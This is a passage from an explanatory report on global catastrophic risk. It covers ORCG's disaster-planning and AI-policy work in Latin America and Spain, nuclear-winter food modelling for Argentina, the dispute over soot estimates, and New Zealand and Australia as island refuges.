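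Some of the dispute is about what "existential" means. The Earth Commission quotes David Obura, a marine scientist who chairs the UN-backed panel on biodiversity, as writing that the risk of several ecological collapses is "of greater existential importance than short-term economic or financial concerns". This can be true even if ecological collapse never threatens to kill everyone.

*12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* distinguishes an infinite impact from the threshold at which a chain of events could lead to one. None of the twelve risks is likely to have an infinite impact directly, but any of them could make societies and ecosystems so unstable that one follows. People weakened by famine could face a new disease without hospitals, or a war fought with nuclear weapons left by fallen governments. Survivors might also fail to rebuild, because earlier generations have used up the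 coal and ores that were easiest to reach. Under Bostrom's definition, a permanent collapse is an existential catastrophe even if some people survive.

The disagreement can be reduced to two numbers. The chance of an existential catastrophe by this route is

chance of collapse × chance that humanity never recovers from it.

A 10 per cent chance of collapse and a 1 per cent chance of no recovery give a 0.1 per cent chance of permanent collapse, the same as Ord's estimate for climate change. If the chance of no recovery is 20 per cent, the chance of permanent collapse is 2 per cent. Nobody has good evidence for the chance of no recovery. Historians can offer some evidence about how societies fall, but every past collapse was local, and survivors could trade with or move to places that had not collapsed. Plans to feed people after a worldwide loss of harvests could make collapse less likely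 and recovery more likely.

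## Adding global catastrophes to disaster planning in Latin America and Spain

The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG), which works in Spain and Latin America, wants Latin American governments' disaster relief officials to prepare for global catastrophes as well as earthquakes, eruptions and floods. A plan to feed people after a worldwide loss of harvests, for example, is of little use unless somebody is ready to carry it out.

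### Why start with the disaster agencies

Most countries in the region manage disasters through a network of committees, from the national government down to the municipalities. After a worldwide crop failure, a government would need such a network to count food stocks, distribute rations and tell people what to expect, and a new office for existential risk would have to build one from scratch.

The existing agencies mostly prepare for disasters their countries have already had. Colombia built its system after the 1985 eruption of Nevado del Ruiz buried the town of Armero, and Honduras did the same after Hurricane Mitch, according to ORCG's *Latin America and Global Catastrophic Risks*. Costa Rica wrote an emergency plan for cyberattacks only after hackers attacked thirty public institutions in 2022. Countries can learn from floods and cyberattacks this way, but nobody may be able to apply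 the lessons of a catastrophe that ruins harvests worldwide.

ORCG's researchers read the region's national disaster plans. Only Ecuador, Panama and Uruguay mentioned epidemics, and only briefly, even though COVID-19 was recent. None of the five countries with the best-developed AI policies had included AI in its disaster plan, and no country had a plan for an abrupt sunlight reduction scenario, in which soot or ash dims the sun for years. ORCG attributes these gaps to planners' bias toward familiar threats, dangers inside their own borders and the near future.

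An invented example shows how much these biases could matter. Suppose that floods kill 100 people a year in some country, and that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a nuclear winter in which 5 million of its people would starve. The expected deaths from nuclear winter are

5,000,000 / 1,000 = 5,000 a year,

or fifty times the deaths from floods. A planner who ranks dangers by the past fifty years of records will give nuclear winter a zero. This doesn't mean that the country should spend fifty times as much on it, because spending should depend on how many deaths a given sum prevents. But if an emergency food plan would save even one in ten of those who would otherwise starve, it would prevent 500 expected deaths a year, and perfect flood defences could prevent only 100.

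Disaster officials may reply that they can barely cope with the disasters they already face. Between 2000 and 2022, 1,534 disasters affected 190 million people in Latin America and the Caribbean, and in 2020 only 14 of the region's 33 countries had a national plan for reducing disaster risk. An official who cannot get money for a river embankment may understandably put off thinking about volcanic winters. ORCG proposes the all-hazards approach, which the EU has also adopted, because the same preparations can help in several disasters. This works well for food stocks and emergency communications, but less well for measures that are useful only when sunlight is reduced, such as plans to move crops to warmer regions. ORCG also cites an estimate that each dollar spent on prevention saves four to seven dollars in disaster response, but that figure comes from ordinary disasters and may not hold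 for a global one.

ORCG wants each ministry to be responsible for the catastrophes it understands best, with the disaster agency supervising and an independent commission checking both. For example, the agriculture ministry would write the plan for a failed harvest, the disaster agency would make sure it fitted the transport and health ministries' plans, and the commission would report on how good the harvest plan was.

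### How ORCG chose its risks

ORCG, then called Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, had offered experts free membership of a network. In February 2023 it relaunched with a small paid team, mostly Colombians, and enough money for three months. Its board consisted of Jaime Sevilla, director of Epoch, which studies trends in AI, and Juan García of ALLFED, a charity that researches emergency food. Through them, ORCG was close to the center of the field from the beginning, though it addressed different governments.

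The team asked which risks Spanish-speaking countries were in an unusually good position to reduce. This is a different question from which risks are largest. Toby Ord's estimates put AI far above nuclear war, but Argentina has no leading AI laboratory and a great deal of farmland. ORCG settled on three areas:

- Climate modelling suggested that Argentina and Uruguay could still feed their people in a nuclear winter, and perhaps export a surplus to countries that were worse off.
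- New diseases are unusually likely to pass from animals to people in Central and South America. The region also has laboratories that handle dangerous germs, including three at the highest security level in Brazil and Argentina.
- Spain was going to test the EU's AI rules before other member states, and it chaired the meetings of EU governments in the second half of 2023, when negotiators finished the AI Act.

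ORCG later added Brazil, bringing its coverage to 20 countries with about 680 million people. It argues that a specialized regional group can adapt its proposals to each country's institutions and win officials' trust, whereas generic advice from abroad may fail or backfire. It also reasons that there must be many more opportunities, since it found so many in nine months. That is plausible, but the remaining ones may be less valuable because a competent team tends to find the best opportunities first.

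Its theory of change, an account of how its work is supposed to have an effect, has five steps:

1. Officials put a global catastrophe on their agenda.
2. They come to understand it.
3. They write it into laws or national plans.
4. The government carries out what it has written.
5. Other countries copy the policy.

### What happened to the Argentine plan

Argentina was the first test of this method. Nineteen technical commissions were drafting a disaster plan for 2024–2030 to replace the expiring 2018–2023 plan. In April 2023 ORCG and ALLFED published a study of how the country could feed itself without normal sunlight. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales' *Informe Seguridad Alimentaria en Argentina en caso de ERALS* includes a passage, apparently by an official involved in the drafting, acknowledging that the national plan did not cover such a scenario and inviting the group to register for the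 commissions' work.

The technical commissions were the right place to begin. According to the government's gazette, the Boletín Oficial, rules dating from 2019 make them the proper mechanism for updating the plan. ORCG wrote a chapter on abrupt sunlight reduction scenarios, and Technical Commission No. 7, which covers information and risk scenarios, included it in its work manual. ORCG lists the chapter among its 2023 publications as a proposal "published as an internal government document".

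The text was therefore included in a manual for the people drafting the plan, but not in the plan itself. The manual can influence what drafters consider, but it doesn't give any ministry a duty or a budget. On ORCG's list of steps, Argentina had reached the second and was approaching the third.

The plan for 2024–2030 never appeared under that title. A new government took office in December 2023, and in April 2026 the security ministry approved República Argentina's *Plan Nacional para la Reducción del Riesgo de Desastres* (2026), which covers 2025–2029. Press coverage focused on familiar dangers. El Cronista's *Contra inundaciones, incendios y sequías* (2026) reports that floods made up 60 per cent of recorded events. ORCG's claim about the manual dates from 2023, so it is not evidence that the chapter remained in the final version.

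Even a chapter in the adopted plan would be useful only if officials rehearsed it. In 2024, ORCG held a tabletop exercise on the Argentine case, in which participants talked through their decisions as an imaginary disaster unfolded. That November, it asked donors for $55,000 to $85,000 to run one with Argentine decision-makers. Such an exercise would test whether the officials named in a plan know what to do.

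### Diseases in Guatemala and laboratories across the region

In September 2023 ORCG published a proposal for preventing and detecting emerging infectious diseases in Guatemala. According to research ORCG cites, the Caribbean coast has the greatest variety of wild-mammal viruses that could infect people, yet ORCG found that naturally emerging diseases there had received little attention or money. Early detection there would also protect other countries, so their governments have a selfish reason to help pay for it.

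Laboratory accidents are a separate danger. Besides the three laboratories at the top biosafety level, ORCG counted 37 at the level below and four at an enhanced version of that lower level. It found that countries had no common rules for these laboratories and collected data differently, which makes their safety hard to compare.

In 2024 ORCG surveyed professionals in nine countries about biosafety, which prevents accidental infections, and biosecurity, which keeps dangerous germs from people who would misuse them. According to ORCG, they most wanted training and stronger regulation, and complained of too little money and government support. The complaint is weak evidence of a shortage, because people often say their own field needs more money. The demand for stronger regulation is better evidence of a need, because they would have to obey the new rules themselves.

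### Spain and the European AI rules

ORCG began its work in Spain in April 2023 with proposals for the AI "sandbox", a supervised trial in which companies try out the rules of the EU's AI Act and regulators find out what works. It hoped Spain's experience would influence how the rest of Europe applied the Act. It followed with a report on managing AI risks in Spain in June. During the final negotiations on the Act, it sent a position paper on the legislation and a note on how to define highly capable AI.

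ORCG states that legislators adopted several of its proposals, but many larger groups were also asking for strict rules on general-purpose models, so it is difficult to know what ORCG added. ORCG also credits the Spanish government with a crucial part in the agreement. That claim is easier to believe, because Spain, as chair, could decide which compromises were considered.

ORCG then joined several of the working groups that discussed the Code of Practice. It also designed the AI Risk Explorer, a project to monitor large-scale risks from AI, and proposed that Europe's public supercomputers be used for safety research and for testing AI models. This work is much closer to that of the Brussels think tanks than to disaster planning, and civil-protection agencies have little to do with it. ORCG's AI work and its disaster planning are connected mainly by the belief that governments should prepare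 for catastrophes they have never experienced.

### A former president's foreword and a reader's objections

ORCG's best-known publication is its report on Latin America, which first appeared at the end of 2023. The 2024 edition has a foreword by Ernesto Zedillo, a former president of Mexico and a member of The Elders, a group of retired leaders that Nelson Mandela founded. His foreword makes ministers more likely to open the report. The Colombian newspaper *El Tiempo* interviewed García, by then ORCG's director, and *El País* in Spain printed an opinion piece by the group.

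The most detailed published criticism came from a reader who commented on the English summary. The reader first objected that ORCG's definition, taken from Bostrom and Ćirković (2008), could include that year's financial crisis, yet the report concentrates on AI, diseases and the loss of sunlight. The reader saw no clear reason for leaving out war, extreme warming and risks that set off others. ORCG's historical example of lost sunlight, the eruption of Tambora in 1815, killed no more than 250,000 people by the reader's account. By comparison, an El Niño event killed 30 to 50 million between 1876 and 1879, mostly in Asia, and also brought a great drought to north-eastern Brazil.

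The reader also thought that Brazil and Mexico, with more than half of the region's economy, barely appeared in the report. The reader doubted ORCG's proposal for catastrophe insurance too, because no existing insurer could survive the losses from a global disaster. An insurer can pay for an earthquake in Chile because most of its other customers are unharmed. In a nuclear winter, all its customers would claim at once, and even if they were paid, there would be too little food to buy.

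ORCG posted no reply under the comment, though the reader had also sent the remarks by email. According to the report, ORCG chose these three risks because scientists and politicians had neglected them, at least from the angle the report takes. Neglect is a good reason for a small group to study a risk, but a government's list of national risks should also include well-known dangers that many others are working on. Latin American scientists have done some of that work. In 2018 the Brazilian climate scientist Carlos Nobre and the American biologist Thomas Lovejoy warned that clearing 20 to 25 per cent of the Amazon could turn much of the forest into savanna. A national planner in Brasília would want to list both that scenario and ORCG's.

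### Money for AI but not for famine

By late 2024 ORCG had funding for its AI work through 2025 but not for its other projects. It warned donors in *Don't Let Other Global Catastrophic Risks Fall Behind* that the boom in AI safety funding might overshadow work on pandemics, food and general risk management. On 30 April 2025 it issued an emergency appeal, saying that all its projects outside AI were at risk. It sought at least 55,000 dollars within a month and would decide whether to continue the projects based on the result.

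ORCG described three projects:

| Project | Estimated cost in dollars |
|---|---|
| Helping Spain, Colombia, Chile and Costa Rica apply an OECD framework for emerging critical risks | 60,000–250,000 |
| A campaign to add the loss of sunlight to Brazil's national risk plan | 50,000–85,000 |
| A biosecurity training workshop in Mexico | 38,000–78,000 |

The three projects would have cost a total of at least 148,000 dollars. With 55,000 dollars, ORCG could have afforded the cheapest version of either the Brazilian campaign or the Mexican workshop, but not both. By 2025, the group's income was pushing it to concentrate on one kind of danger, which it had set out to stop governments from doing. It is unclear whether the appeal succeeded or whether any of the work on food or diseases was still going on in 2026.

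### Universities and parliaments

ORCG has also tried to interest the region's academics in global catastrophic risk. In Mexico it took part in a colloquium on the subject at the National Autonomous University (UNAM), and by April 2025 the two organizations were preparing a joint book. It also planned a study with Mexico's social security institute of how hospitals had responded to COVID-19, which doctors could use to develop training materials for the next pandemic. In Colombia, Mónica Ulloa of ORCG spoke at a colloquium on how to measure disasters. Such events can recruit researchers, but universities need regular courses or permanent posts in the subject for it to outlast one group's funding.

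Two parliaments in the region have committees for the future. Uruguay's committee has studied emerging technologies and work, and in September 2023 it hosted a world summit of such committees, with AI as the main subject. Chile's has worked on climate change, AI and the protection of brain data. ORCG sees these committees as allies because their members can consider a danger before any agency is responsible for it, although they can't force a ministry to stock food or inspect a laboratory.

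### The example of Tlatelolco

In 1967, less than five years after the Cuban missile crisis, Latin American diplomats opened the Treaty of Tlatelolco for signature in Mexico City, a success that existential-risk groups elsewhere would like to imitate. Its members promised not to make, acquire or host nuclear weapons, and all 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined. The five recognized nuclear powers promised in a protocol not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against them. ORCG cites the treaty, along with the region's work on the convention against biological weapons, as evidence that Latin America has the will and the ability to help reduce global risks.

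ORCG's most recent example is the Belén Communiqué of February 2023, which called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The report on Latin America attributes it to every country in the region, but ORCG notes elsewhere that Nicaragua, Grenada and Dominica did not sign. Later that year the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on these weapons, with Costa Rica, Ecuador and Mexico among the sponsors.

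The treaty's members gave up weapons that none of them had, and they did not persuade the United States or the Soviet Union to give up any. A similar agreement on AI would do little about a dangerous model in California, but it could matter if companies moved to Latin America to escape rules elsewhere. Governments in the region could then jointly refuse to host large training runs without safety checks. ORCG thinks the region may attract more of the computing industry, and Google and Microsoft have already invested in Uruguay.

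The treaty also took a long time to cover the countries that mattered most. Argentina and Brazil both pursued sensitive nuclear technology for years and did not fully join until 1994. In 1991 they had set up a joint agency through which each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear sites. The two rivals accepted the kind of mutual inspection that an AI treaty between the United States and China would need. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task, however, because they can weigh and count nuclear material, and nobody can yet measure the danger of an AI model in a comparable way.

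## Feeding a country when sunlight is blocked: the Argentine study

The Treaty of Tlatelolco keeps nuclear weapons out of Latin America, but smoke from a distant nuclear war could still reach the region. If enough smoke rose high enough, harvests would fail on every continent for years. ORCG and the food charity ALLFED have calculated what Argentines could eat after a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia. They found that the country would go hungry if it carried on as usual, but could have a large surplus if people ate the crops now used for animal feed and fuel.

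### How smoke or ash dims the sun

Nuclear weapons would start thousands of fires across a city at once. If the fires merged into a firestorm, a column of hot air would carry soot many kilometres up. Rain clears soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but almost no rain falls in the stratosphere, which begins 10 to 17 kilometres above the ground. Soot that gets there absorbs sunlight, heats the air around it and rises further. Winds spread it around the globe, and it takes years to sink back down. Less light reaches the surface, so land and sea cool. Less water then evaporates from the seas, so less rain falls.

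A very large volcanic eruption sends sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it forms tiny droplets that reflect sunlight. The main effect usually lasts a year or two. After Tambora erupted in Indonesia in 1815, snow and frost ruined crops in Europe and North America during the "year without a summer". *Resiliencia agrícola en América Latina*, a policy brief by Ulloa Ruiz, Torres Celis and colleagues, puts the chance of an eruption at least that large at about one in six per century. The next one may be near Argentina, since the Diamante caldera on its border with Chile erupted on this scale about 450,000 years ago. Tambora cooled the world by about 1°C at most, whereas a severe nuclear winter would cool it by 7 to 15°C.

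Nobody knows how likely such a war is. Ulloa Ruiz, Torres Celis and colleagues (2024), in *Soluciones alimentarias resilientes para evitar la hambruna masiva durante un invierno nuclear*, the main account of the Argentine calculation, use a probability of about 1 per cent a year. Over a century that adds up to

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 per cent.

The policy brief, which shares three authors with the study, gives about 10 per cent per century. Either figure would justify some planning, but they differ so much that no one should rely heavily on either.

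### From soot to famine

Lili Xia of Rutgers University in New Jersey and her colleagues published the best-known famine estimates in 2022. They put six amounts of soot into a climate model, simulated the effects on crops and fisheries, and worked out how many people each country could keep alive on a minimum ration without importing food. The table gives their results for the world after two years and the change in Argentina's output of the main crops and sea fish.

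| Soot (million tonnes) | War | People who would starve | Change in Argentine output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | India–Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 255 million | −2.5% |
| 16 | India–Pakistan, 250 small weapons | 926 million | +7.4% |
| 27 | India–Pakistan, 250 larger weapons | 1.4 billion | −7.5% |
| 37 | India–Pakistan, 250 still larger weapons | 2.1 billion | −18.4% |
| 47 | India–Pakistan, 500 of the largest | 2.5 billion | −32.7% |
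| 150 | United States–Russia | 5.3 billion | −73.9% |

Crops worldwide would yield 7 per cent fewer calories in the mildest case and up to 90 per cent fewer in the worst. Even a 7 per cent drop would be larger than any since the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization began keeping records. Argentine output would rise in one scenario, which suggests that the figures for single countries are rough.

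Farming would stop in countries as far north as the United States and Russia after an all-out nuclear war, according to Penn State's *How would nuclear winter impact food production*. The Grocer's *With the nuclear threat level raised, what would an apocalypse mean* cites one estimate that world food stocks would run out within four to seven months, but harvests could remain poor for about a decade.

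Xia and her colleagues assume that food trade stops and that farmers do little to adapt, but later researchers have relaxed these assumptions. In 2025 Yuning Shi and colleagues at Penn State found that a full-scale war would cut the world's maize harvest by about 80 per cent. Planting varieties suited to the cold would increase that reduced harvest by about 10 per cent, a small gain compared with the loss. ALLFED's global model, in *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade* (2024), also includes rationing, trade and unconventional foods. Together these measures could greatly reduce the famine, though this depends on countries continuing to sell food to each other.

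### ALLFED and its foods

ALLFED's co-founder and director, David Denkenberger, works at the University of Canterbury in Christchurch, New Zealand. Grilo (2023), in *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could greatly mitigate global famine*, reports that ALLFED has team members on every continent except Antarctica. The charity prepares for shocks that could cut households' food supply by 5 per cent or more. Its subject, how people would eat after a catastrophe, grew directly out of the core's founding texts, although the core's research had mostly been about prevention. Jehn and colleagues date the start of a distinct literature on food and resilience to 2015.

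Its researchers look for resilient foods, which people could produce in quantity when normal farming fails. The most familiar are crops that tolerate cold. Farmers would plant potatoes, wheat, rapeseed and northern varieties of maize closer to the equator, in fields that had become too cold for soybeans. They would have to begin at once, because the worst harvests would come two or three years after the catastrophe. They would also need enormous amounts of seed, and instructions for growing crops that were new to many of them.

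Simple greenhouses of plastic film over a frame would keep other crops warm enough to grow. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales' *Food Security in Argentina* (2023), an earlier version of the Argentine study, recommends expanding the country's greenhouses roughly 360-fold in two years, from 6,500 hectares to about 2.3 million. This would require huge quantities of plastic, and Argentina imports many of the materials for making it. The greenhouses would also have to withstand the local wind and hail.

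Seaweed grows quickly on ropes in the sea, which cools less than the land. Jehn and other ALLFED researchers have estimated that new farms could produce the equivalent of 45 per cent of the world's food needs within 9 to 14 months, if much of the crop went to animal feed and fuel. People can eat only limited amounts because seaweed is hard to digest and often contains too much iodine. Argentina harvested more than 30,000 tonnes of wet seaweed a year at its peak in the 1960s and 1970s, but the industry has almost disappeared. A specialist told Riesgos Catastróficos Globales that the country still had the technical knowledge but lacked trained workers and equipment, especially rope.

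Factories could make food without sunlight. Paper mills already process wood, and with extra equipment they could use acid or enzymes to break its cellulose into sugar. Other factories could feed natural gas to bacteria and dry them into a protein powder. Both methods need electricity, specialized parts and months of construction. Sugar also supplies energy but no protein, fat or vitamins. War could disable the industry both methods depend on. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (2025) treats this as a separate danger, since electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions could damage power grids.

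### Argentina's calories, before and after

ORCG considered only Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, because other researchers were already studying English-speaking countries such as New Zealand. It compared their supply chains, political stability and expected harvests, and chose Argentina over Uruguay and Chile because Argentina could produce the most food.

In a normal year, Argentina produces about 28,000 kilocalories of food per inhabitant per day, more than 13 times the 2,100 that an average person needs. Much of this goes to animal feed and biofuel, and cows turn only a small part of their feed into meat or milk. After these and other losses, about 4,800 kilocalories are left for people.

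Suppose now that 150 million tonnes of soot reach the stratosphere. In the worst period, total output falls to a little over a quarter of the normal level:

28,000 × 0.28 ≈ 7,800.

That would still be plenty for everyone if people ate it themselves. If meat and biofuel producers carried on as far as they could, only about 1,500 kilocalories would be left for people, or 71 per cent of what they need. Even this figure is somewhat optimistic, because it assumes that everyone receives an equal share and that a shortage of feed makes farmers slaughter enough animals to halve its use.

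The rescue plan has three stages:

| Stage | Kilocalories per person per day |
|---|---|
| No change except rationing | 1,500 |
| People eat the crops that now go to animals and biofuel | 7,800 |
| Farmers also move crops, and workers produce seaweed, sugar and protein | At least 8,400 |
| Farmers also build many greenhouses and almost double the cultivated area | 14,000 |

The first change would determine whether Argentina had a famine or a surplus. Argentines would need 2,100 of the 7,800 kilocalories, leaving 5,700 for export. Dairy cows could live on straw and other plant waste, but the government would have to stop most breeding for meat and expand slaughterhouses to avoid wasting the animals.

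The more unusual foods add much less. Wood sugar and bacterial protein together provide only about 200 kilocalories per person per day, from month 15 to month 35, and in the model they go to animal feed. They would matter more in a country with little animal feed to redirect.

In the final stage, farmers extend cultivation from 37 million hectares to about 72 million over three years by ploughing half of the land now used only for pasture. With the full 14,000 kilocalories, Argentina could feed

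(14,000 − 2,100) / 2,100 ≈ 5.7

foreigners for each of its 46 million inhabitants, or about 260 million people. This agrees with the policy brief, which says more than 250 million. Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues also give a figure of almost 300 million, which probably includes the Argentines. The exports could matter a great deal to the region. Without preparation, according to the policy brief, more than 120 million people could die in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Paraguay and Uruguay.

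### How far to trust the sum

The result for Argentina's own population is more reliable than the export figures. Xia and her colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a separate model. They estimated that 1.2 million Argentines would starve if livestock farming continued, and none if people ate half of the animals' feed. This result doesn't depend on seaweed, new greenhouses or extra land.

The 14,000 kilocalories require far more to go right. Newly ploughed pasture would probably yield less than established fields, but the study's separate estimate of the gains from expansion assumes equal yields. New fields also need fertilizer. Argentina used 5 million tonnes in 2020 and made 2.3 million itself. Doubling both the fields and the fertilizer would raise imports from 2.7 million tonnes to

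10 − 2.3 = 7.7 million,

almost three times as much. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales suggested buying nitrogen fertilizer from Brazil and the United States, but in this scenario the United States has just fought a nuclear war. Its report also noted that only 12 per cent of the most easily cultivated land had irrigation, and that expansion could mean clearing forests.

Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues used a program that allocates food stocks and harvests over ten years to save as many lives as possible. Its plan depends on knowing in advance how long the cold will last. A minister would not know this, and might release too much grain in the first year or hoard it while people went hungry. Argentina's provinces also have their own constitutions and emergency laws, so the national government could not simply order them all to ration food or stop raising cattle. And if it banned exports to calm voters,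 as rice-producing countries did in 2007–08, the surplus would not save lives abroad.

In 2023 the team calculated that Argentina could just about feed itself without adapting if it managed its stocks well, and that the full set of measures would produce five to seven times what its people needed. By 2024 the estimates had fallen to 71 per cent of the population's needs without adapting and four to six times with the full set of measures. Both versions support redirecting animal feed, but because the estimates have changed, a government should not promise its neighbours a particular tonnage of food.

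### How much soot would rise

All of this depends on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, which scientists still dispute. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a war in which India and Pakistan used 100 small weapons. The fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but only about 0.2 million reached the stratosphere. Rain soon removed most of the rest, and the effect on the climate was slight.

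Alan Robock of Rutgers, who also worked on the 2022 famine estimates, and two colleagues objected that Reisner's team had modelled the fire on a suburb of Atlanta with plenty of open space. They thought a crowded South Asian city would contain much more fuel. They also criticized the team for simulating less than an hour of fire and leaving out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses, which can push smoke higher. Reisner's group replied that denser fuel did not change its main conclusion.

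Researchers at another weapons laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, found in 2020 that the answer depended strongly on how much fuel there was to burn. With 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre, most of the soot stayed low, but with 160 kilograms it reached the stratosphere and cooled the world for several years. The disagreement is therefore partly about what modern cities are made of and how much of it would burn.

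Evidence from past fires is inconclusive. Atomic bombing caused a firestorm in Hiroshima but not in Nagasaki. Smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells in 1991 mostly stayed low, contrary to some scientists' warnings. In 2017, however, smoke from Canadian forest fires entered the stratosphere and rose further as the sun heated it. This supports the theory of how soot climbs once it is high enough, but it is little evidence of how much soot a burning city would send there.

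A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, reviewed the evidence in 2025. It found large uncertainties at every stage, from the number of weapons and the fuel in cities to how high the smoke would rise and how crops would respond. It called for more research, including comparisons between models, and did not endorse any one estimate of the soot.

The low estimate would change some of the Argentine conclusions. It is about 25 times smaller than the 5 million tonnes that Xia and her colleagues assumed for a similar war. If the same correction applied to a war between the United States and Russia, the soot would fall to

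150 / 25 = 6 million tonnes.

This is only a rough guide, because American and Russian cities might burn differently. But 6 million tonnes of soot would reduce the world's harvest by more than any shock on record. Argentina's output might fall by only a few per cent, so it would have no reason to plough up its pastures or convert its paper mills. Countries with less food would be in greater danger. According to the policy brief, even 5 million tonnes could kill up to a million Colombians. Plans to ration food, keep trade open and use less grain for animals and fuel are therefore worth having under either estimate of soot. They would also help after a large volcanic eruption.

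### What anyone has tried

Many of the techniques already work individually. Farmers grow seaweed and greenhouse vegetables commercially, companies have made animal feed from bacteria that live on natural gas, and Germany produced sugar from wood during the Second World War. But nobody has built millions of hectares of greenhouses in two years, or converted a country's paper mills in a few months while its trade was collapsing.

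ORCG's tabletop exercise could test decisions but not crop yields. In the policy brief, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues call for crop experiments under simulated conditions, climate and farming models for individual countries, and studies of whether farmers could switch varieties in time. The crop experiments should probably come first, because a trial of potatoes and northern maize in a cold, shaded greenhouse would cost much less than a protein factory and would test the yields that most of Argentina's calories depend on.

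## Surviving as an isolated country: New Zealand and Australia

New Zealand, like Argentina, could probably grow enough food to survive a nuclear winter. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, the researchers who have studied its position most closely, worry more about what would happen once ships stopped bringing fuel, medicines and spare parts. Boyd runs Adapt Research, a small consultancy in the South Island town of Reefton, and Wilson is a professor of public health at the University of Otago. They think remote countries with food to spare should prepare to keep a modern society running through a catastrophe in the northern hemisphere. These countries' own people would benefit first, but a country that still had working factories, hospitals and universities could also help other survivors rebuild.

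Researchers use the word "refuge" for a place where people could survive a global catastrophe. *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) says a refuge should be isolated and self-sufficient, and ideally independent of the Earth's surface, like a deep shelter or a base in space. An island country cannot escape dim sunlight, but it already has farms, schools and people with many different skills. This partly answers an objection from earlier writers, reported in *Islands as Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* (Turchin and Green, 2019), that refuges would rarely help because most catastrophes would either leave survivors elsewhere or kill everyone in the refuge too. A bunker for a hundred people is useful only in the narrow range between these extremes. An island country could be useful more often, because a disaster that leaves millions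 of survivors could still destroy industry almost everywhere else.

### Closing the border to a disease

Boyd and Wilson began with pandemics. In *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics* (2020), they proposed ranking islands so that governments would know where preparation was most worthwhile. Their trial ranking of 20 island states, based on published data on location, population, resources and society, put Australia first, New Zealand close behind and Iceland third. They presented the ranking as an illustration, and thought later researchers should ask how islanders felt about living in a designated refuge. This matters because a refuge has to close its border early, perhaps to its own citizens abroad. New Zealand came close to this during COVID-19, when citizens overseas had to compete for places in quarantine hotels.

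The pandemic was the first real test of this idea. Boyd and Wilson concluded in *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* that islands had done relatively well. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a later review that Boyd co-wrote, reports 64.8 excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal years) per 100,000 people on islands and 194.3 elsewhere. Places that tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it had slightly fewer deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, while the rest had 166.5 excess deaths per 100,000. Good government, as well as policy, probably explains some of this gap, since a weak state could hardly have attempted elimination.

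COVID-19 tested New Zealand's border controls but not its ability to survive without imports, because fuel, medicines and eventually vaccines kept arriving from abroad. A much deadlier disease might keep sailors and refinery workers at home, and the country would then have to manage without these supplies.

### Which islands could feed themselves

In *Islands, nuclear winter and trade disruption*, Boyd and Wilson first estimated how much food 38 island countries could produce in a nuclear winter. They took each country's calorie production per inhabitant and reduced it by the losses that Xia and her colleagues had modelled. They then removed every country that fell below 2,200 kilocalories per person a day, roughly what a person needs to avoid losing weight. Five countries passed in the worst case, which assumes 150 million tonnes of soot. The table shows these five and two that failed. The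 figures come from the preprint, and peer review changed some of them but not the conclusions.

| Country | Normal output (kilocalories per person per day) | Output in the worst case | Extra people it could feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 12,938 | 9,483 | 85 million |
| New Zealand | 9,569 | 4,000 | 4.2 million |
| Iceland | 11,660 | 3,486 | 214,000 |
| Vanuatu | 3,280 | 3,146 | 132,000 |
| Solomon Islands | 3,385 | 2,939 | 231,000 |
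| Indonesia | 4,670 | 1,854 | 44 million too few fed |
| Philippines | 2,454 | 979 | 61 million too few fed |

New Zealand's surplus, for example, is

5.1 million × (4,000 − 2,200) / 2,200 ≈ 4.2 million people.

These numbers are rough. Xia's team modelled four crops and sea fish, whereas New Zealand mostly produces milk and meat from grass, which may suffer less than crops.

The surplus is also relevant to the fear that hungry refugees would overwhelm a refuge. Few people could cross thousands of kilometres of ocean after a war, but Indonesia is close to northern Australia. On these figures, Australia could cover Indonesia's whole shortfall and still have food left, though not enough for the Philippines as well. Shipping grain north would probably be easier than turning back boats, and it would save far more lives. But the five countries' combined surpluses could feed only about 90 million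 people, less than 2 per cent of the five billion who would starve in Xia's worst case.

Boyd and Wilson then compared the islands on 13 factors, including food, energy, manufacturing, health, political stability and defence. Among the eight islands that could feed themselves in at least the mildest nuclear winter, Australia had an average rank of 2.1, New Zealand 2.5 and Iceland 2.8. The gaps are small, and every factor counts equally. Some measures are also poor guides to life after a catastrophe. The measure for communications is the share of people who use the internet, which is weak evidence of whether anyone could repair the network without imported parts. Australia produces more than three times the energy it uses, but much of that is coal and gas for export, and it imports most of its petrol and diesel.

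### A surplus made of milk

RNZ (2023) reported that a separate study by Wilson, Boyd and Marnie Prickett found that New Zealand's main food exports contain 3.9 times as much energy as its people eat. In a follow-up, *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, Wilson, Payne and Boyd (2023) estimated how much of the food New Zealanders need could come from frost-resistant crops. The table applies the losses in their four scenarios to both figures.

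| Scenario | Loss of production | Exports as a multiple of what New Zealanders eat | Share of needs met by the frost-resistant crops now grown |
|---|---|---|---|
| War without a nuclear winter | None | 3.9 | 74% |
| 5 million tonnes of soot | 8% | 3.6 | 68% |
| Major war, by a 1980s New Zealand estimate | 28% | 2.8 | 53% |
| 150 million tonnes of soot | 61% | 1.5 | 29% |

The two columns differ so much because the exports are mostly dairy. In Boyd and Wilson's preprint, the country's food exports equal 393 per cent of national intake, and dairy accounts for 338 of those percentage points. In the worst winter, all other food exports would meet only 23 per cent of the population's needs.

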